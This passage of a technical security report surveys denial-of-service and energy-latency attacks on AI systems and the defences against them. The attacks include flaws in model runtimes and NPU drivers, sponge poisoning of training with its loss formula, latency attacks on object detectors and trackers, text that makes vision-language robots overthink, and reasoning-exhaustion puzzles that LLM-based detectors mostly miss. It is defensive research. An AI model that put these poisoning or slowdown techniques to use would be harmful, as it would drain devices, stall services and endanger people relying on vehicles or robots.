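ONNX Runtime had at least two relevant flaws in early 2026. Aikido's *Microsoft.ML.OnnxRuntime is vulnerable to Null Pointer Dereference* (2026) reports that a malformed model crashes the program in versions 1.23.0 to 1.24.0. Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026) describes a missing check, fixed in version 1.24.2, in the package that developers build into apps for Apple devices. An attacker may be able to exploit the second flaw by influencing the model's input, so accepting only trusted model files is not a complete defence.

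Some flaws affect the tools used with a runtime. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44512* describes a crash in the ONNX library when it converts a malicious model between versions of the ONNX format. Developers usually do this conversion on their own computers before releasing an app, so the crash would interrupt their work without affecting customers.

There is little recent evidence on LiteRT. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936* (2026) is a new listing of a buffer overflow from 2022. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* describes an integer overflow that a crafted TensorFlow Lite file can trigger in Arm NN, a separate library that can run the same files. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-LITERT-302* recommends treating LiteRT models as packaged code, because they can contain operations that read files on the user's machine.

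### Drivers that can bring down the phone

A crash in a runtime normally closes one app. A driver runs with much higher privileges, so a crash there can restart the whole device.

iOS 26.6, released on July 27, 2026, fixed a flaw in the software for Apple's AI chip, the Neural Engine. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) warns that an app could use it to cause "unexpected system termination" on the iPhone 11 and later models. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) lists a second Neural Engine flaw with the same effect. A copy of Apple's iOS 26 notice on Devicebase shows that Apple had fixed another in September 2025.

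Samsung's driver for the neural processing unit (NPU) in its Exynos chips has had similar flaws. STAR Labs' *Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Null Pointer Dereference Leading to Denial of Service* reports one that an ordinary app could exploit on a Galaxy S24+. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-62815* (2026) describes another that lets a local attacker with few privileges crash the system.

The June 2026 security bulletin from the Android Open Source Project (2026) lists a driver flaw in the EdgeTPU, Google's AI chip for Pixel phones. The flaw could give an attacker more privileges. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) covers an integer overflow in the chip's own software. According to the description, an attacker needs root access (full control of the system). Someone with root access could shut down the phone anyway, so the overflow adds little to the risk of an availability attack.

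An attacker must get code onto the phone before exploiting any of these flaws. The motive for attacking availability alone is weak, because someone who has persuaded a person to install a malicious app usually has more to gain from stealing data than from restarting the phone.

### Is a score of 9.8 realistic?

The ExecuTorch flaws score 9.8 out of 10 in the OSV entries, on the assumption that an attacker can reach the runtime over a network, without a login or any action by the user, and can seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other assessors have made very different assumptions about similar flaws.

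| Flaw | Assumed route | Assumed serious harm | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch loading (CVE-2025-54950) | Network, no action by the user | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 9.8 |
| ONNX conversion (CVE-2026-44512) | Network, after an action by the user | Availability | 6.5 |
| Samsung NPU driver (CVE-2025-23100) | An app on the phone | Availability | 5.5 |
| Samsung NPU driver (CVE-2025-54334) | Network, no action by the user | Availability | 7.5 |

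The last two rows describe the same type of mistake in the same driver. The record for the higher-scoring flaw, CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-54334* (2025), doesn't explain how an attacker would reach the driver over a network, so the lower score is more believable. *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates an out-of-bounds read in ONNX at only 4.3, even though an exploit is public.

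The 9.8 score is defensible as a worst case. A library's developers can't know how every app uses it, and an app that automatically downloads and opens models from strangers would fit its assumptions. If the user has to choose the file, the same formula gives 8.8. If the assessor also treats opening a file as a local attack, the score falls to 7.8.

The assumed harm is also uncertain. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) classifies the ExecuTorch flaw as an out-of-bounds read. A read can crash a program or expose data but doesn't normally change anything, so the high integrity rating depends on the possibility of running code. On a phone, that code would start inside the app's sandbox, which restricts its access to other apps, so an attacker would need a second flaw, perhaps in a driver, to take over the phone.

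### How a hostile file could reach a device

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who receives the file |
|---|---|---|
| App update | Control of the shop's build system or app store account | Everyone who installs the update |
| Separate download | Control of the server that supplies the model | Everyone whose app fetches the file |
| Public repository | A hostile model that the shop's developers decide to use | Everyone, once the shop releases it |
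| Shared file | A persuasive message | People who open the file in an app that accepts models |

The first route adds little to the danger of a compromised update, because an attacker who can change the shop's app can insert malicious code directly without needing a flaw in the runtime. The same applies to models delivered with the app through its store. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026) describes this delivery method for models of 2–3 gigabytes.

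Downloading a model separately from the app is more dangerous if the app doesn't check who made the file. The download server may hold only models and be less protected than the system that builds the app, but one changed file on it could reach every customer.

Developers can also fetch a hostile model themselves. NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) describes a setting in ONNX's download function that suppressed both the warning about unofficial sources and the request for confirmation. A script that used the setting could load a model from an unknown publisher without anyone noticing.

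Shared model files mostly threaten people who experiment with models, because an app such as a shopping app has no reason to open a model sent in a message. Devices with a fixed model are even harder to attack. Cygan and colleagues rated one ExecuTorch flaw as difficult to exploit because it affects a method common on small embedded devices, where manufacturers typically build the model into the device's software.

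If someone opens a malicious file once, it causes one crash, and deleting the file solves the problem. If an app stores the file and loads it at every start, the app may crash each time before it can download a replacement. Reinstalling helps only if the app doesn't download the same file again. A crash in a system service could interrupt AI features in several apps, and a crash in a driver could restart the phone.

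A hostile model file usually stops one device at a time, unless the attacker controls a source that many devices trust. This differs from a request that crashes a cloud server, which can interrupt service for many users at once.

### One model shared by many apps

Phones increasingly provide a model as a system service, so apps don't each need their own copy. On Android, a service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano. Muntenescu and Gaymond's 2026 talk, *Gemini Nano on device*, puts the shared model at three to four gigabytes. AICore also keeps the model up to date, according to Android Developers' *Gemini Nano*. Apps that use the service never load their own model files, which removes the routes in the table above, but they all depend on the same service and updates.

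The service also needs rules to stop one app from taking all the capacity. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes three:

- An app that sends too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error and should wait progressively longer before each retry.
- An app can also exceed a longer quota, such as a daily one, based on its battery use.
- Only the app that the user is currently working with may use the model. Requests from the background fail, even from apps that Android allows to keep running for tasks such as playing music.

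Muntenescu and Gaymond, who work on Android at Google, described a less strict version of the last rule. They said that background requests wait in a queue behind the active app, and that some developers process large batches overnight while the phone is charging. Planning for the stricter written rule is safer for developers, since an app that relies on the queue may get errors instead.

Under either version, a malicious app in the background would struggle to crowd out the shop's app. An attacker could still try to use up the shop's own quota. For example, if the app summarised every message a customer received, a stranger could send hundreds of messages and leave the customer without summaries for the rest of the day. The app can prevent this by summarising only the messages the customer opens. Google's overview gives no figures for the quotas, so developers have to test how soon their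 app reaches them.

Apple places similar restrictions on the model it provides to apps. An Apple employee quoted in *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework* said rate limiting applies when the device is on battery power and the app is running in the background. The limits can be hard to diagnose. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, Enderlyn tried several changes to an app, but the errors stopped only after the analysis moved to a separate window. Apple's staff could only guess that the system had previously treated the work as a background task.

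System updates can also cause failures that look like an attack. A developer reported in *Is Core AI capable of submitting Neural Engine requests in the background?* that Core ML could use the Neural Engine from the background in iOS 26 but not in the first test version of iOS 27. *Core ML memory usage is dramatically higher with an Xcode 27 build* is about another change. iOS 27 counts memory used by the Neural Engine towards the app instead of the system. This makes it harder for one app to take up memory unnoticed, but an app that used to stay within its memory limit might now exceed it and close.

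Google's Chrome browser also offers websites a shared copy of Gemini Nano. Visiting a website takes less effort than installing an app, so limits on each site matter even more in Chrome.

### Protecting the app and the device

The shop can start by signing its model with a private key. Before the runtime reads any part of the file, the app should check the signature with the matching public key and reject any file that someone else has made or changed. Signing protects against a compromised download server, but not against a malicious model that the shop's own developers took from a repository and signed.

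Validation can catch some of those files. To check that a section of length *l*, starting at position *o*, fits into a file of size *S*, a programmer might write

*o* + *l* ≤ *S*.

If the sum overflows, a section far outside the file can pass this test. A safer version is

*o* ≤ *S* and *l* ≤ *S* − *o*,

because neither part can overflow when the numbers are unsigned (never negative). Cygan and colleagues recommend checks like this throughout ExecuTorch, with all validation in one place and no option to switch it off.

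An app can also set stricter limits than a general library can. ExecuTorch's developers can't easily choose one memory limit that suits every model, but the shop knows what its own model needs. If that is 2.5 gigabytes, the app can reject any file that requires more than three.

A file can pass these checks and still cause trouble, so the app can run the model in a separate process with limits on time and memory, as a server can with risky inputs. This uses some extra memory and adds a little time to pass data between the processes, and iOS gives apps less freedom to do it than Android does.

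To avoid crashing every time it starts, the app can save a note before it loads a model and delete the note once loading succeeds. If the note is still there at the next start, the app should skip that model and return to the previous one.

Cygan and colleagues also suggest writing the next generation of ExecuTorch in a memory-safe language such as Rust. An out-of-bounds access would then stop the program instead of corrupting memory. This would make it much harder for an attacker to run code, but the app would still close unless the runtime ran in its own process.

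Isolation designed to keep a model secret may not help with crashes. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences in the research literature address theft of the model or other intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. They map defences by their effect on confidentiality and integrity, not availability.

Developers can use fuzz testing to find many flaws before attackers do. A fuzz-testing program feeds large numbers of malformed inputs to the software and watches for errors. A fuzz test that Cygan and colleagues describe as relatively simple produced 23 of their 42 findings. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) automatically built tests for more than 1,800 functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow. They found 42 unknown bugs, of which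 developers had fixed eight.

Fuzz tests need tools that detect invalid memory access directly, because crashes reveal only some bugs. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of which corrupted or misread memory without any visible error. These two studies tested the large frameworks that developers use to build models, so their counts don't show how many bugs reach phones.

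A fix protects customers only once it is on their devices. When a runtime is compiled into an app, the shop has to rebuild the app with the fixed runtime, release it and wait for customers to install it. Updating another app on the same phone doesn't help, because each app has its own copy of the runtime. The shop should keep a list of the runtime versions in every release that customers still use, and switch off the local model in old releases if a serious flaw appears.

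Customers depend on the phone's manufacturer for updates to drivers and Core ML. Google Project Zero (2026) reported a flaw in the driver for the Pixel 10's video chip on November 24, 2025, and Google released a fix 71 days later. An app developer can't shorten that wait, but can offer a setting that runs the model on the main processor if the AI chip's driver is crashing.

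## Draining batteries and missing deadlines on devices

An attacker can make a phone, camera or robot useless without crashing it. These devices have limited battery charge, cooling capacity, memory and time, and heavy computation uses up all four.

### What a device runs short of

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues ran an image classifier continuously on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor. The phone drew about 6.3 watts for most of the test, enough to empty its 4,600 mAh battery in under three hours.

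Even with an ordinary model that nobody had attacked, heat slowed the phone well before the battery ran low. At first the phone drew 9.3 watts and took about 19 seconds for each pass through the test images. After about three minutes it drew 6.3 watts and took about 25 seconds.

For a device that controls something, a late result can be worthless. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If processing takes 140 milliseconds, the device has to skip about three in four pictures or fall behind. If it queues them all, after ten seconds it will be working on a picture more than seven seconds old.

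### Training a model to waste energy

Sponge examples can reduce the energy that some chips save by skipping zeros, but only for one input at a time. Sponge poisoning does so for every input by changing how the model learns. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make its prediction error as small as possible. An attacker who controls part of the training minimises a different quantity:

prediction error − *λ* × number of non-zero activations.

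A larger *λ* puts more weight on wasting energy. The number of non-zero activations changes in jumps, so training methods can't optimize it directly. The attacker instead uses a smooth estimate in which each activation *a* contributes *a*²/(*a*² + *σ*). When *σ* is tiny, this contribution is 0 if *a* is zero and close to 1 for almost any other value. The model still classifies images correctly, so a company that outsources its training and checks only accuracy would accept it.

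According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, poisoning 5–15% of training updates raised energy use by up to 57% on a simulated zero-skipping chip. Wang and colleagues tested whether real phones were also vulnerable by running two small image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and the older Snapdragon 845 chips. Each run started with the phone fully charged, in flight mode and at minimum screen brightness.

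The table shows their results for the newer chip. The last column is power multiplied by time. The last three columns leave out the first ten passes, which ran before the phone's speed had settled.

| Model | Battery used | Average power (watts) | Time (seconds) | Energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 16% | 6.3 | 2,229 | 14.1 |
| MobileNetV3, weak poisoning | 17% | 7.0 | 2,027 | 14.1 |
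| MobileNetV3, medium poisoning | 20% | 7.0 | 1,933 | 13.5 |
| MobileNetV3, strong poisoning | 21% | 7.1 | 2,033 | 14.4 |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 16% | 7.0 | 1,620 | 11.3 |
| MobileNetV2, poisoned | 20% | 6.9 | 1,626 | 11.2 |

The current and voltage readings don't show the clear effect that appears in the battery percentages. The strongly poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12% more power than the clean one but finished 9% sooner, so it used only about 2% more energy. The poisoned MobileNetV2 used slightly less energy than the clean version. The percentages come from Google's Battery Historian tool, and the researchers warn that Android's estimates for individual apps often contain considerable errors.

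On the Snapdragon 845, poisoned models used two or three percentage points more battery than clean ones, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They suggest newer chips are more vulnerable because they have better accelerators. That is plausible, but these measurements are weak evidence for it.

In their 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues report this study's battery consumption as 14–21%, which is easy to misread as the extra drain. These figures are the total battery use per run for the different models, and the 14% is for a clean model on the older phone. The review's summary table instead lists a "25% battery drain", which matches the relative increase from 16% to 20%. This was the only availability study among the review's 17 attack papers, so there is little other evidence from phones to compare it with.

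### Why longer outputs drain more

SkipSponge, an attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, edits a finished model instead of interfering with its training. It changes the biases, which are constants that a network adds to its intermediate results, so that fewer activations are zero. The attacker needs less than 1% of the training data. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised energy use by 1.4–13.1%, depending on the model and dataset.

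The phone's owner might not notice even the 13.1% increase. If the model accounts for a fifth of the phone's energy use, the phone would use 2.6% more energy in total, and a battery that used to last ten hours would last about 15 minutes less. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues argue that small increases can add up to substantial costs over long periods. That matters more to a company with a large fleet of battery-powered sensors than to one phone owner.

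NMTSloth, an attack on translation models described by Gu and colleagues, had a much larger effect. It changes as little as one character of a sentence so that the model keeps generating text until it reaches its length limit. On a mobile device, these inputs used more than 30 times as much battery as ordinary ones. The effect is larger because every extra token repeats the whole decoding step, whereas removing zeros can only take away the saving from skipping them.

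The 30-fold figure applies to each attacked input. Suppose an app normally uses 1% of the battery each day to translate messages. If one message in 100 carries the attack, the app uses about 1.3%. If every message does, it uses 30%. To drain the battery, an attacker would therefore need to send a large share of the messages the app translates, and would have less opportunity if the app translated only on request.

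Preparing a separate attack for each input can also take too long. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses and suit low-power sensors. The attack increased the network's internal operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times, but preparing one input took about four minutes on a data-centre chip. A pattern prepared once and reused for every input increased operations by only 9–24%.

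### Sending easy inputs to the cloud

Systems that answer easy inputs on a device and send the rest to the cloud save time and cloud capacity only if most inputs are easy. DeepSloth, an attack from 2021, targeted a network whose first layers ran on a device and whose remaining layers ran in the cloud. Small changes to the images kept the early layers from becoming confident enough to answer. The device sent 96% of the images from one dataset and 99.97% from another to the cloud, causing the 11-millisecond average delays mentioned earlier. Gu and colleagues note that the attacker needed only about two milliseconds of computing time per image. DeepSloth also cut accuracy by 75–99% when the attacker had full access to the model, so the owner would probably notice the wrong answers before the delays.

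*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on other users of the cloud model. In its system, the device sends an image to the cloud if the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers is below 0.72. The attack narrows this gap by changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range.

Raising the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, as described earlier, required full access to the device's model. An attacker who could see only whether each image went to the cloud reached 88.5%, using up to 31 attempts per image. Changes developed on a different model reached 69.4%.

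The cloud model could process about 36.5 images a second. The devices handled 50 a second in total and normally sent about 23 of them on, which kept the cloud model 63% busy. If attackers supplied half of the 50, the cloud received about 11.5 ordinary images and 25 altered ones a second, which was all it could handle. In general, the share of requests an attacker must control to reach the cloud's limit is

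(*c* − *q*) ÷ (*a* − *q*),

where *c* is the cloud's capacity divided by the total number of requests, *q* is the share of ordinary inputs sent on, and *a* is the share of attack inputs sent on. Here, that is (0.73 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 0.5.

At that point, ordinary users' 99th-percentile delay at the cloud model rose by a factor of 10.5, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. Repeating the test with other arrival patterns gave the range of 2.3 to 12.8 mentioned earlier. The delay under attack was always 1.6–1.7 seconds, and the factor varied mainly because the normal delay ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds.

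These delays come from a simulated queue that used measured processing times but left out network delays. The cloud model also processed only one image at a time. By the formula, a second chip would have prevented the overload by raising the cloud's capacity to 73 images a second, above the 50 that the devices produced. The result is a warning for services that already run close to capacity and accept a large share of their requests from strangers.

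An attacker who can choose which images to send doesn't need to alter any, because nearly half of the ordinary images already went to the cloud. Among eight images picked at random, there was a 99% chance that at least one did. Cleaning images to remove alterations wouldn't stop this attack, and it also failed against altered images. The researchers tried 12 cleaning methods, such as compression and blurring, but an attacker who allowed for the cleaning still got at least 99.8% of the altered images sent to the cloud. The researchers propose instead limiting how many images from each source can be sent to the cloud.

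### Flooding detectors and trackers

An object detector discards boxes whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. It then compares the remaining boxes, of which there are normally few, to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that latency attacks try to raise most of the scores above the threshold, so that NMS has to process those boxes too.

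*Overload* (2023) tested such an attack on Nvidia's Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. Two versions of the YOLOv5 detector normally took 16.4 and 11.5 milliseconds per image. The attack made them take 13 and 11 times as long, or about 210 and 130 milliseconds. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, either delay would make the detector miss several frames.

Flooding a detector can also make it miss real objects. Gu and colleagues report that Groundswell, a 2026 attack, raised one detector's processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A less aggressive version preserved 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds, within the researchers' limit of 30. An attacker who wants the detector to appear normal may therefore be limited to delays too short to cause harm.

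Self-driving systems usually pass the detector's results to a tracker, which follows each object from one frame to the next. The tracker predicts where each known object should be and compares those predictions with the new boxes. With *M* known objects and *N* new boxes, it compares *M* × *N* pairs, and choosing the best matches can take even more work. The tracker keeps false objects in memory for a while after the detector stops reporting them, so the work builds up over several frames.

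SlowTrack exploits this accumulation. It caused the 454-fold slowdown of tracking and the 28-fold slowdown of a whole camera system described earlier. In a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, it slowed tracking far less, by a factor of about 43, from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678.

In a driving simulator, about 95% of the test cars crashed under SlowTrack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. Delay may not have caused all of these crashes. In the Jetson test, a standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1, so a car would have had almost no reliable information about its surroundings even if the results had arrived on time.

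Some newer detectors don't use NMS, and their processing time hardly changes under attack, but they can still overload the tracker. Gu and colleagues summarise the results of *TrackFlood* (2026) on three such detectors. With one common tracker, changing each pixel by up to about 3% of its range slowed the whole system by a factor of at most 1.5 and caused no missed deadlines. Changes of up to 13%, which are easier to see, slowed one system by a factor of 13.5 and made it miss every deadline.

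Those tests altered digital images, which an attacker can't normally do inside a moving car. SlowPerception instead projected patterns into the scene and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 35 metres. The researchers reported a 97% collision rate, but this too came from a simulator. CP-FREEZER sent malicious data to a car that shares sensor readings with nearby vehicles. It delayed each frame by more than three seconds and succeeded in every trial on a real test vehicle, but it works only on cars that accept such data.

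### The case against detector attacks

*Latency NMS Attacks*, published in 2025 by Jean-Philippe Monteuuis, Cong Chen and Jonathan Petit, is the most thorough independent test of detector attacks. They tested the four attacks with public code, including Overload, across seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and three datasets. Gu and colleagues examine the results in detail.

The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or between different sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a camera uses. Two of the attacks each use a single reusable pattern, which stopped working on a different dataset even when both datasets showed road scenes. But the attacks still worked after the researchers converted the model to other file formats, which developers often do before putting a model on a device.

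The finding about delay is less direct because the researchers timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes rather than timing every attack on every platform. They then calculated how many boxes it would take to exceed a limit of 100–500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, it would take more boxes than the models could produce, since YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On an ordinary processor, the delay from an attack could reach two seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second for YOLOv8.

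This is good evidence that the attacks rarely cause long delays on graphics processors. It doesn't rule out shorter delays, which can still matter because a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds to process each one. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Overload's result of about 210 milliseconds on the Jetson NX. Gu and colleagues point out that the original attack papers left out important settings, including how the software ran NMS, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

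The researchers' results on defences should be treated with more caution. When they lowered the maximum number of boxes in the detector's final output from 300 to 10, the count under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applies this limit after NMS, so the count would have fallen even if NMS had taken as long as before. Such an emission cap, which restricts the results leaving a stage, reduces the work passed to the tracker in each frame. However, false objects can still build up over time, and a cap of 10 would discard real objects on a crowded street.

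An image-cleaning model also reduced the final count to about its normal level. This is better evidence that the workload fell, because the cleaning happens before detection and probably leaves fewer boxes for NMS. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the cleaning, and similar defences against GateDrain failed when the attacker knew about them.

The study suggests that an attack on an unknown camera is unlikely to succeed. The risk is greater for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy one, identify the AI model it runs and prepare an attack that works on every copy. The study covered only one family of detectors and did not test attacks on trackers.

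### Signs that slow a robot down

Text in a camera's view can also slow robots that use models combining vision and language. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* tested four texts on three models, using 3,000 road images. The models had to give a one-sentence driving decision. The texts made them take 1.15 to 6.96 times as long, depending on the text and the model.

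When the researchers placed prompts from the earlier OverThink and ThinkTrap attacks in the images, two of the models barely slowed down, but OverThink's prompts slowed the third by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. An attack that works in a chat window may therefore fail when delivered through a robot's camera.

The researchers also printed a text on an A3 sheet and put it about two metres from the camera of a robotic vehicle. The three models took 2.0, 2.1 and 4.7 times as long as usual. The attack can therefore work through a real camera, but the vehicle was standing still in an office. A moving robot's camera would capture the sheet from changing distances and angles, and perhaps only briefly.

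These models were already too slow to control a moving car. In one example, a response to an image with harmless text took 8.2 seconds, and the attack raised this to 47.7 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so a faster system would have to handle braking even without an attack. The attack is more relevant to decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as where a delivery robot should go next. A robot that stops safely while it waits would lose about 40 seconds at each sign.

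Other attacks stop a robot from acting but don't increase its computing time. FreezeVLA uses an altered image to make a robot's model ignore further instructions. Its average success rate across three models was 76%. Gu and colleagues count this as denial of action, like the false safety warnings described earlier. A monitor that measures only computing time could miss such an attack, so the robot also needs a check that it is making progress on its task.

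## Limiting the work that any request or customer can claim

A service can try to recognise and block hostile requests, or it can limit how much work any request may cause. Unlike detection, a limit doesn't require the service to decide whether a request is an attack, because it applies equally to attackers, careless programmers and customers with long questions.

### Why detectors miss costly requests

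Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of detection against ReasoningBomb's puzzles, with Qwen3-32B as the target. Before the model answered, they screened each prompt with a filter for improbable text and with GPT-4o, which judged whether the prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together, these checks flagged 0.2% of the puzzles. When GPT-4o was given the first 2,000 tokens of the response instead, it flagged 1.3%. All the checks combined flagged only 1.6%.

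The same checks caught every Engorgio and AutoDoS prompt. A ReasoningBomb prompt is harder to catch because it is a difficult puzzle. The combined checks flagged 1.1% of honest competition mathematics problems, almost the same rate as for ReasoningBomb prompts, so a flag gave the operator very little evidence of an attack. A newer judge than GPT-4o might do better, but a hard puzzle takes the same computation whether a student or an attacker sends it, and its text may contain nothing that shows which of them did.

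Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that attackers can keep adapting a prompt until a detector misses it, but they cannot raise an output limit by rewording the prompt. A limit errs by restricting honest users, and the operator decides how many are affected by choosing where to set it.

### What limits cost honest users

Qwen3-32B generated an average of about 12,700 tokens for legitimate competition problems, so a limit of 4,000 tokens would cut off many answers that users of a mathematics tutoring service need.

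A low output limit doesn't remove the damage either. Liu and colleagues tested four output limits by sending a server simple factual questions and then replacing 10% of them with ReasoningBomb puzzles.

| Output limit (tokens) | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Computing time used by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8K | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
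| 16K | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32K | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

Throughput for honest requests fell by 28% at the lowest limit and 50% at the highest. About ten percentage points of each fall would have occurred even if the puzzles had required no more work than ordinary questions, because the puzzles took the place of honest requests. The server handled one request at a time, so the figures don't apply directly to a server with continuous batching.

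The shop can set a strict limit with little harm, because its parcel answers average 200 tokens and a limit of 1,000 would rarely affect a customer. Gu and colleagues argue more generally that a limit causes few problems where the work has a natural maximum, such as the number of objects on a road, but many where nobody knows how hard the next legitimate question will be.

### Recognising runaway reasoning

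In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RADAR, a method designed to stop useless reasoning while leaving useful reasoning alone. Whatever the sender's intent, RADAR monitors the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It measures how attention divides between the prompt and the text generated so far, and how similarly the model treats words that appear in both. A small classifier uses these measurements to sort the response into one of four states: direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection or persistent looping. The classifier's accuracy averaged 89.8% across five open models.

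In successful LoopLLM attacks, the classifier's combined probability for the two harmful states passed 50% by about token 1,000 on average, well before repetition began at about token 2,140. For questions with missing premises, it passed 50% by about token 450, and repetition began at about token 4,450. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often a long answer to a legitimate request would cross the same threshold.

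Once RADAR detects a harmful state, it can shift the attention weights back towards their normal pattern. This reduced the average share of responses that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, although one model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

RADAR therefore partly answers the objection to limits, since it can end some useless responses without shortening good ones. But more than a quarter of the attacked responses still looped, and only a hard limit would stop those. The main tests didn't include ReasoningBomb, whose puzzles might lead to reasoning that the classifier correctly labels as effective. RADAR also needs access to the model's attention, which the shop doesn't have when it rents a model.

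### Capping what enters a stage and what leaves it

A limit protects a stage only if it applies before the resource-intensive work. A cap can limit either the work entering a stage (an admission cap) or the results leaving it (an emission cap).

Suppose an object detector produces 10,000 candidate boxes and reports at most 300 after removing duplicates. If the software compares every pair of boxes before discarding the surplus, it makes about 50 million comparisons, and the emission cap of 300 reduces work only for the next stage. An admission cap of 1,000 candidates would reduce the maximum to about 500,000 comparisons. The emission cap can also reduce the work of removing duplicates if the software stops once it has kept 300 boxes, which takes at most about three million comparisons after sorting. Gu and colleagues note that a widely used routine for removing duplicates doesn't stop early.

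For decoding, an output-token limit is both kinds of cap, because each output token takes a decoding step.

The limit on output does not restrict prefill, so the operator needs a separate limit on input. If a customer sends a 30,000-token document and allows only a 200-token answer, the model must still read the whole document before it writes anything. On the Qwen3-8B server described earlier, that prompt alone would use about 4.4 of the 25 gigabytes available for the KV cache.

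### Admission caps in an object tracker

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested admission caps against SlowTrack, an attack that fills a tracker with false objects. The tracker matches known objects to new boxes in three stages. Before each stage, TrackShield caps the number of known objects and the number of new boxes at about the 99th percentile for ordinary video. In the main test, the caps allowed at most 564 object-box pairs per frame. Without them, 1,678 tracked objects and 500 boxes could produce about 839,000 pairs.

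TrackShield also has an anomaly detector that monitors counts such as the number of tracked objects. When the counts look unusual, it limits new objects and deletes suspicious ones. The researchers tested the caps and the detector separately on a Jetson AGX Orin.

| Condition | Mean tracking time (ms) | Mean number of tracked objects | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 | 20.5 | 0% |
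| Attack, no defence | 139.90 | 1,678 | 100% |
| Attack, detector only | 44.18 | 365 | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 | 490 | 79.6% |
| Attack, both | 6.27 | 1.8 | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the caps, but the system met its 50-millisecond deadline reliably only with both measures. With the caps alone, matching in each frame was limited, but the tracker still had to store and update the false objects it had excluded from matching, and their number kept growing throughout the test.

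The full defence kept the tracker fast but not useful, because it deleted every new object during a sustained alarm, including real ones. The tracker ended up with about two objects, compared with about 20 in the same scene without an attack. On ordinary video, the defence lowered a standard accuracy score by 1.06 points at a cautious setting. The most aggressive setting reduced the score from 57.2 to 14.7, according to Gu and colleagues' survey. The test also favoured the defence, because the caps came from clean frames of the same video.

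Another tracker remained far too slow under attack, even though TrackShield's caps worked as intended. It computes a description of each box's appearance before the caps apply, and that step took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

### Limits for a language model service

OWASP recommends limits on input size, requests per user, processing time and queued actions. It doesn't suggest values, so each operator has to work them out from its own traffic.

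| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input-token limit | Prefill work and the memory for one prompt | Long answers |
| Output-token limit | Decoding steps for one answer | Long prompts |
| Reasoning budget | Reasoning before the answer | The length of the answer itself |
| Requests per minute | New requests from one customer | The work in each request |
| Tokens per minute | One customer's total work over time | Many requests at the same moment |
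| Concurrency limit | One customer's requests running at once | The size of each request |
| Memory quota | One customer's share of the KV cache | Several accounts with one owner |
| Fair queueing | One customer's share of new work when others are waiting | Memory that running requests already hold |
| Skip-ahead admission | Waiting behind a request that doesn't fit | A cache that is completely full |
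| Extra capacity | Nothing, but more work is needed to cause a delay | The bill |

A reasoning budget works best when it is separate from the limit on the answer. If reasoning and the answer share 4,000 tokens, reasoning about a puzzle can use all of them, and the shop pays for a response that contains no answer. With 3,500 tokens for reasoning and 500 for the answer, the server can end the reasoning at its limit and have the model answer based on its reasoning so far.

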